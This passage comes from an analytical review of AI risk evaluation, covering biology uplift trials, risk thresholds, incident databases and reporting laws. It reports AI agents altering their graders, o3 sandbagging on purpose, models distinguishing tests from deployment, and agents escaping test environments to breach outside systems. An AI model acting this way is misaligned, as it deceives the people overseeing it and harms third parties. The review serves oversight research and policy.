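Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

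Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. They also succeeded at that task more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, against 63% of those without it, and that difference was significant.

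The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead at later steps. A pooled analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing the low completion rates, estimated the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

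The models' benchmark scores had pointed to a larger effect than the trial found. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose author on this subject also worked on the trial. The trial surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk. High scores had therefore been a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory, and laboratory work is only part of the path to harm.

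Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task. The second is that participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyse images, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

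The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one continuous process. But a determined person could spend more than eight weeks on the work or find a skilled partner.

The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only after six of the eight weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Anthropic has since concluded that its later model Fable 5 could, without safeguards, give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology.

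### Trials on computers and on paper

Models from the same period helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. The trial was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned people with technical backgrounds to use AI or not, while ten others alternated between the two.

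On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. The experts had no more than 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts. It also does not show that a novice with AI could replace an expert in laboratory work.

The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. A model's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what people will achieve with it.

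Uplift also depends on what the comparison group already has. In one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53% and the comparison group scored 58%, which was not a meaningful difference. This suggests that much of a model's help may come from finding and explaining published information, but the evidence is weak because an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models affected the task.

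Nearly 90% of the participants who used AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards in place at the time.

A later and larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), measured how well 527 non-experts could write plans for an attack involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others used the model to revise a plan they had already written. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

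Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical weapons cases they examined and 68% of the radiological ones. A test of instruction quality would therefore have ranked the two areas as equally dangerous, but the model gave material help in only one. Amazon, which led the study, then trained the model to resist the problem and strengthened its content filters. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

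The study has weaknesses too. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups by experience with AI but do not describe the assignment as random. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are specialists' predictions. The researchers also used a strict correction for testing many measures at once, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for looser corrections in safety research, because overlooking a dangerous model can do far more harm than a false alarm.

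Stronger models appear to help more with this kind of work. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, describes a virology uplift trial in which participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but plans with four critical errors would probably still fail. The trial also cannot show whether newer models have narrowed the gap between written work and the laboratory.

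### Should thresholds measure capability or risk?

These results raise the question of whether capabilities are the right thing to set limits on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one per billion flight hours on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely. An AI developer might similarly promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a stated amount.

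Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict. For example, a model might be able to give dangerous advice, but malicious users may have no access to the model, or society may have improved its defences.

The same omission could also make a threshold too lenient. If a model's users grow from a thousand to a billion, the danger could rise enormously even while the model's capability stays just below the threshold.

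The main argument for capability thresholds is that testers can measure what a model does on a set of tasks, but nobody can reliably estimate how often people will use it to cause a disaster. Koessler and colleagues accept this and add that risk thresholds would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates of the risk of rare or new catastrophes tend to range very widely. Suppose a company will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and its experts' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000. The company could use those estimates to justify either releasing the model or withholding it. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety and erring on the side of caution.

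As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of the path to harm to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. Companies would base their decisions mainly on these capability thresholds. The estimated likelihood of harm would still be uncertain, but everyone could see the assumptions behind the thresholds and revise them.

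*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores reflect what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

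Stelling and colleagues want each measure of a dangerous capability to be paired with a measure of safeguards. If a model reached a certain level of ability, its safeguards would have to reach a certain level of effectiveness. For a model that can write attack code, the second measure might be how often attempts to get around its refusals succeed. A company that monitored only capabilities would not notice if that rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

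### Scores that are too high or too low

A capability score can misstate what an AI system can do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of detailed records of AI agents at work and reviewed reports by other testers. Some agents had scored too well because they found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs, and others had altered the code that graded them.

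Grading by AI can also inflate results. Jin and colleagues found that an AI judge scored answers 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues used its scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

Errors that lower a score are more worrying for safety, because they can hide a hazard. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which a scoring fault caused testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In other tests, problems with using tools accounted for at least half of the failures. Agents may also run out of time or computing budget on tasks they could otherwise have finished.

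Some tests count a refusal as a failure to do the task. But a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and a user who gets past the refusal can then use that ability. A hazard record would need separate results for what the model can do and how well its refusals work.

Models sometimes do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one test, o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalized for doing too well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Reading a model's written reasoning can expose sandbagging, but only if the model writes down its real reasoning.

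A test can also become saturated, which means that nearly every new model scores close to the top and the test can no longer separate them. According to METR, companies used to cite models' below-expert scores on biology questions to help rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so the results no longer offer that reassurance, but they do not prove that the models are dangerous either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

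Good test scores may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. Kirgis and colleagues cite research finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a popular programming benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

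However, a criminal may not need professional-quality work. Someone who sends an attack to 10,000 computers can succeed even if it fails on 9,990 of them. Unreliability matters more in a long laboratory project, where one mistake can ruin weeks of work. How much a capability score overstates the danger therefore depends on the kind of harm.

### How short a warning can be

A threshold gives useful warning only if developers have time to act between the first sign of a capability and the point at which it becomes dangerous. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, rose quickly. The leading models scored under 1% when *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

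The model got its perfect score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. A developer that used only the standard setup could therefore have placed the model well below a threshold it was able to pass.

A company that tested a model on ARC-AGI-3 in March and its successor in November would have seen almost no sign of the tested ability the first time and complete success the second. An alert threshold at 50% would have given no advance notice. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, and dangerous abilities may develop more slowly, especially if they depend on physical work.

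Trials with people take much longer than tests of this kind. METR says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run such a trial for every release.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. Researchers would then run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift was too high. This would be much quicker, but reliable predictions need many trials with comparable tasks, and few exist. The Active Site result also shows that forecasts made with knowledge of the benchmarks can be badly wrong.

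METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, with faster tests for each release in between. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build. The plan works for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards after release. If the company has published the model's files, anyone who copied them can keep using the old version.

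## What AI databases and laws count today

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can write working attack code and use it to break into a practice network. Nobody has lost any data or money. Whether this finding enters a public record depends on how the record's keepers define an AI incident, and their definitions differ.

### One test result under the databases' definitions

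The best-known definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

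The OECD's category of hazard is much broader than the one used at a chemical plant. In the pentane example, the full tank, the stuck float and the vapour cloud that never ignited would all be OECD hazards. The attack-code finding is also an OECD hazard, because somebody could plausibly use that ability to shut down a hospital. It is not an OECD incident, because it has harmed nobody.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, accepts events of alleged "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording to a 2021 paper by Sean McGregor, which covered cases where AI caused or very nearly caused real harm. A break-in on a practice network probably falls outside this definition, because it does not come close to harming anyone.

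The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) includes events that only potentially cause harm. But by its definition, the event must also be sudden, become public and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A test result therefore does not qualify unless news of it sets off a crisis.

The table compares the test result with two versions of a scam that uses AI-generated pictures.

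| Definition | Dangerous ability found in a test | Bank stops the scam before the victim pays | Victim pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No | No | Yes |
| OECD hazard | Yes | Yes | No, it is an incident |
| AI Incident Database | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Probably not | Possibly, if it becomes public | Yes, if it becomes public |

Database editors do not always follow their own definitions. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matches for 2025 included three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave such answers. Some editors might therefore also accept a published report about attack code.

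### How the OECD turns news into a count

The OECD applies its definitions automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards any that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads a summary of each remaining event and labels the event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

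The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. An event that the monitor first labels an incident can become a hazard if one article reports an injury but two others speculate about what might happen. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists write.

To catch duplicates, the monitor compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and uses a third model to decide whether to merge them. The OECD gives no error rate for any of these steps and says it does not independently verify the news reports.

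On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in a single headline total. The total was 18,935 on about 10 November, so the monitor was adding roughly 29 entries a day. Of the 20 newest entries, 12 were hazards and eight were incidents.

The OECD monitor's yearly totals have risen steeply. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, lists about 2,700 entries for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. According to the report, changes in media coverage and collection methods affect these totals. The OECD introduced its current classification method in November 2024, just before the 70% jump from 2024 to 2025.

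The AI Incident Database is much smaller than the OECD's monitor and grew more slowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor had nearly 13 times as many entries in 2025.

Part of the rise comes from the growth of AI news in general. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety either, because more articles about new products would lower it without preventing any harm.

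### Speculation and duplicates in the monitor

Five of the 12 hazards among the newest entries in December concern the fear that AI will break widely used encryption. One describes a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up to prepare for this. Another reports that Google and Mozilla are dropping an encryption standard, and a third that regulators want banks to upgrade their systems. The other two describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, to below $50,000, but the monitor did not merge them into one entry.

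The fear may be well founded, but these five news stories are about one hazard, and counting them separately is like counting a tank once for every inspection. Each precaution the companies announce adds to the total, even if the precautions work and the danger falls.

Three more of the 12 December hazards are warnings from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Another is Tesla's plan to have its cars driving themselves worldwide by 2027. None of the 12 is a near miss. November's entries included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

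The clearest near miss among the 20 entries involved an 81-year-old man in Taiwan. He was about to send money to a scammer who had used AI-generated pictures, but bank staff and police recognised the fakes and stopped him. Under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard, because no harm occurred. The monitor labels it an incident, even though its own explanation describes the harm as averted.

The monitor also makes the opposite mistake. It labelled a November entry about Hyderabad, India, a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred, although according to its summary, AI-assisted attacks had resulted in significant financial fraud. Two examples cannot establish an error rate, but they show that even the monitor's separation of actual from potential harm is unreliable.

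The monitor can count an event several times if it leads to later news, such as lawsuits, inquiries or new laws. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be logged as a separate event. For example, an entry dated 10 November concerns an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website in June. It appeared because the prime minister had announced a new AI regulator in response. If the monitor had also logged the first reports, it would have counted the breach twice.

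### What studies of the databases have found

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents combines three things: how widely people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm is reported. If use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm, the count triples (2 × 0.75 × 2) even though AI has become safer to use.

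Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two entries from 2024 described one person each. The 12 from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarised harm to large groups. Entries rose sixfold, while estimated cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither increase measures how much the real danger changed, since harm in 2024 may have gone unreported.

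A few people strongly influence what gets recorded. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in May 2024. Seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70% of the incidents, and most of the top news sources were American or British. At AIAAIC, 47% of the 905 entries concerned the United States alone.

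Agarwal and Nene also looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and questioned whether three were incidents. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. The other two were about companies using other people's images and videos to train AI. Six entries are too few to estimate how often AIAAIC's editors misclassify events, but they show how much the count depends on the definition of an incident.

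Famous companies get more news coverage, so they are likely to have more incidents on record than obscure ones with the same failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built from news overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Sudden, shocking harm is also more likely to make the news than slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases and notes that these databases probably undercount gradual effects such as emotional dependence. It also warns that they may record related events separately.

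These biases probably change over time, which makes them a bigger problem for measuring trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects in the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when the public pays more attention to AI, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is much the larger problem, but doesn't measure it. Attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage over time while the share of others has shrunk.

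News databases are useful for finding individual cases and give a minimum for the amount of harm. They are much weaker evidence of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Adding speculative hazards to actual incidents makes the total even weaker evidence, just as irrelevant reports dilute a count of serious precursors.

### What the laws require companies to report

Companies see many events that never reach the press, so a legal duty to report them could fill some of the gaps. But the main laws require reporting of much less than the OECD's definitions cover.

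| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | The EU revised the timetable for high-risk systems in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
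| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as defined in California | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

The attack-code finding would not qualify as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, which defines one as an event or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A rights breach can happen without anyone being hurt, but the other outcomes require actual damage.

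The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, the files needed to run a copy. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the Code's third draft also asked for the chain of events behind an incident and a root-cause analysis. These details would show which barriers failed, which news articles seldom do.

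SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines require harm: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

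The fourth part applies even when no harm has occurred. A developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies this as the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU AI Act that currently does not require confirmed harm.

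The clause does not apply to deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out. A developer may have to report a lie the model tells while writing the company's software, but not the same lie told in such a test. This exception keeps routine test results out of the state's files, but it also leaves out much of what developers know about deception. The developer is also the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

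An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, which sets a much lower threshold and includes the deception clause.

Neither the EU nor California requires companies to publish their incident reports, and no report filed under either law appears to be public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Mengesha and colleagues point out that different authorities in the EU receive the reports and that none has to combine or publish them. Researchers therefore cannot yet use legal filings to check the news databases.

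### When AI agents broke out of their tests

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that the reach of these laws is uncertain. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

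The breaches would count as incidents under the broad definitions, because the agents broke into real organisations' computers. The OECD's monitor labels a December entry about them an incident. It is much less clear whether they were serious incidents under EU law, because that could depend on how much damage they did, and the AI Act exempts research activities.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act applies at all to models that escape a test. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays Euronews' reporting.

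On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation.

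SB 53 would probably not cover most of these events. The public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so only the deception clause could apply. According to the World Internet Conference report, misconfigured test environments gave Anthropic's models access to outside systems, so they may not have needed to deceive anyone. OpenAI's model did get around its controls. Whether that was reportable would depend on whether the model used deception, what the test was designed to bring out, and how much the event increased catastrophic risk.

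The public learned of these breaches because the companies and the institute disclosed them. An equally serious breach at a less open company might not appear in any record.

### Who counts near misses

Sidhu and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that AI, unlike more mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found three related gaps in SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, combines related events that are individually too small to report, or lets an event move up in priority because the harm would be irreversible.

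Schwab and colleagues found similar weaknesses in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. In their view, this means enforcement can begin only after harm occurs.

The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that six had relatively stable arrangements for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing", compared with 16 for monitoring risks. But under the scoring rules in its appendix, a country can be counted among the six without tracking near misses.

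To reach the second-highest tier, a country needs an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and published evidence that officials have handled specific cases. The top tier also requires a way to share information, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database. A country could therefore reach either tier without collecting reports of near misses. The item on near misses also covers hazardous situations and precursors of major risks, so a country that meets it might track only one of the three.

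Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction apart from the EU, California and New York had mandated AI-specific incident reporting. This seems to conflict with the finding that six of 24 countries have a legal duty to report. The discrepancy may be partly because many countries rely on older rules. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties often use channels borrowed from other areas of law, and a study's count may include or exclude these duties. The 24 countries also include France, Germany and Italy, which all come under the EU AI Act.

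### The case for narrow and wide definitions

A narrow definition makes it easier for a company to know when it must report. It is easier to agree that someone has died than to agree on what could plausibly cause a death. The OECD's monitor shows how broadly "plausibly" can be interpreted. An ambiguous definition is an inconvenience in a database, but a company that misreads a legal definition may be fined.

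Sidhu and colleagues note that wide definitions also create more work for the companies that write reports and the authorities that read them. The UK institute's 19 events came from only ten test runs, so a developer that runs thousands of tests could have many more to report. Officials who receive too many trivial reports may miss a serious one.

Companies also worry about liability and trade secrets. If a company reports a near miss and an accident follows, a victim's lawyer could use the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to underreporting. A duty to report everything might also encourage companies to look less hard for problems.

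One argument for wider definitions is that developers may detect a dangerous event but not the harm that follows. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft within hours but never learn what they did with the model. Similarly, it may never learn what a user did after getting the model's help with a biological weapon. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* argues for raising the alarm before harm under three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the route to harm and the harm itself. Under SB 53, a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury, which may be too late to prevent the worst of the damage.

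A chatbot's bad advice may do little harm to each user but a great deal across millions of them. A rule that covers only serious incidents would leave out all of these cases, so some researchers want companies to report all incidents and near misses, regardless of severity.

Experience in aviation weakens the objection about liability. EU rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting of aviation safety events, remove identifying details from the reports and protect the people who file them from punishment. Lawmakers can remove the threat of punishment without narrowing what should be reported, as Denmark did for its air traffic controllers.

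The objection about clarity is stronger, but it applies more to vague definitions than to broad ones. A law could list specific events that companies must report before anyone is hurt, such as stolen weights or an agent that breaks into an outside system, without covering speeches, forecasts or every test result. The EU's Code already sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights. California's deception clause covers another such event, although the developer still has to judge how much the risk has increased.

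## Whether capability warnings came before real harm from AI

Requiring companies to report dangers before they hurt anyone is worthwhile only if some of those dangers would otherwise cause harm. People have been warning about cyberattacks, biological weapons, influence campaigns and harm to vulnerable users for long enough to allow a first check of whether real harm followed.

How early a warning came depends on what counts as one. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers, predicted that AI would make hacking cheaper and propaganda more effective. If general predictions like these count, nearly every harm from AI came years after a warning. A hazard record would contain evidence about actual models, so each comparison here starts with the first prominent warning based on tests of a model or on its output. It ends with the first serious harm in which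 someone with direct evidence, such as the developer or a government agency, confirmed that AI played a part.

### Cyberattacks

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published results from early tests of leading models. Several solved simple hacking challenges written for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Earlier that year, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. According to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks.

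The first detailed cases came in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. A person directed that operation throughout. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which people did much less. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

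Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work in that campaign, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The model's output sometimes included made-up login details or mistakenly described public information as secret.

The UK test results came 15 months before Anthropic's August report. Anthropic gave a more urgent warning in autumn 2025, but harm had already occurred. It argued that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point, partly because its tests showed AI's abilities doubling in six months. By then it had reported the extortion case and, in mid-September, detected the espionage campaign.

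Many more cases followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking operator with apparent links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. A lone activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals stole access tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

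CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a case from the report that did not involve a break-in. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. An unused flaw is a hazard, but it would not appear in a count of victims.

Reports from outside the AI companies became frequent in November 2026. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) described a ransomware group's AI-automated attacks on schools. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that a single attacker used AI agents to steal the records. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that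 India's computer emergency agency had warned of attacks that set off unauthorised payments.

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents the same month. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that four succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity and water supply. The attackers breached two of these operators but caused no major disruption. The NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in the UK since September.

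The warnings were right that attacks would increase, but only partly right about the methods. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a wave of software updates as skilled people used AI to find hidden flaws. But the attacks that the NCSC described in November mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Anthropic likewise found no entirely new techniques in its 2026 cases, in which AI had made old methods faster and cheaper.

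The harm has also been smaller than the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. These reports describe stolen records and fraudulent payments, which are serious for the victims, but no deaths or long failures of essential services.

It is also unclear how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without a model. A rise in reported cases may reflect more investigators looking for signs of AI.

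### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the US Senate of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study what its models could contribute to biological weapons.

The three years ended in July 2026, and no AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. But the warning was about what AI would make possible, and several developers took that possibility seriously enough to add safeguards in 2025.

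The most detailed public evidence of possible misuse comes from five cases in Anthropic's 2026 report. All involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. Their research could lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons.

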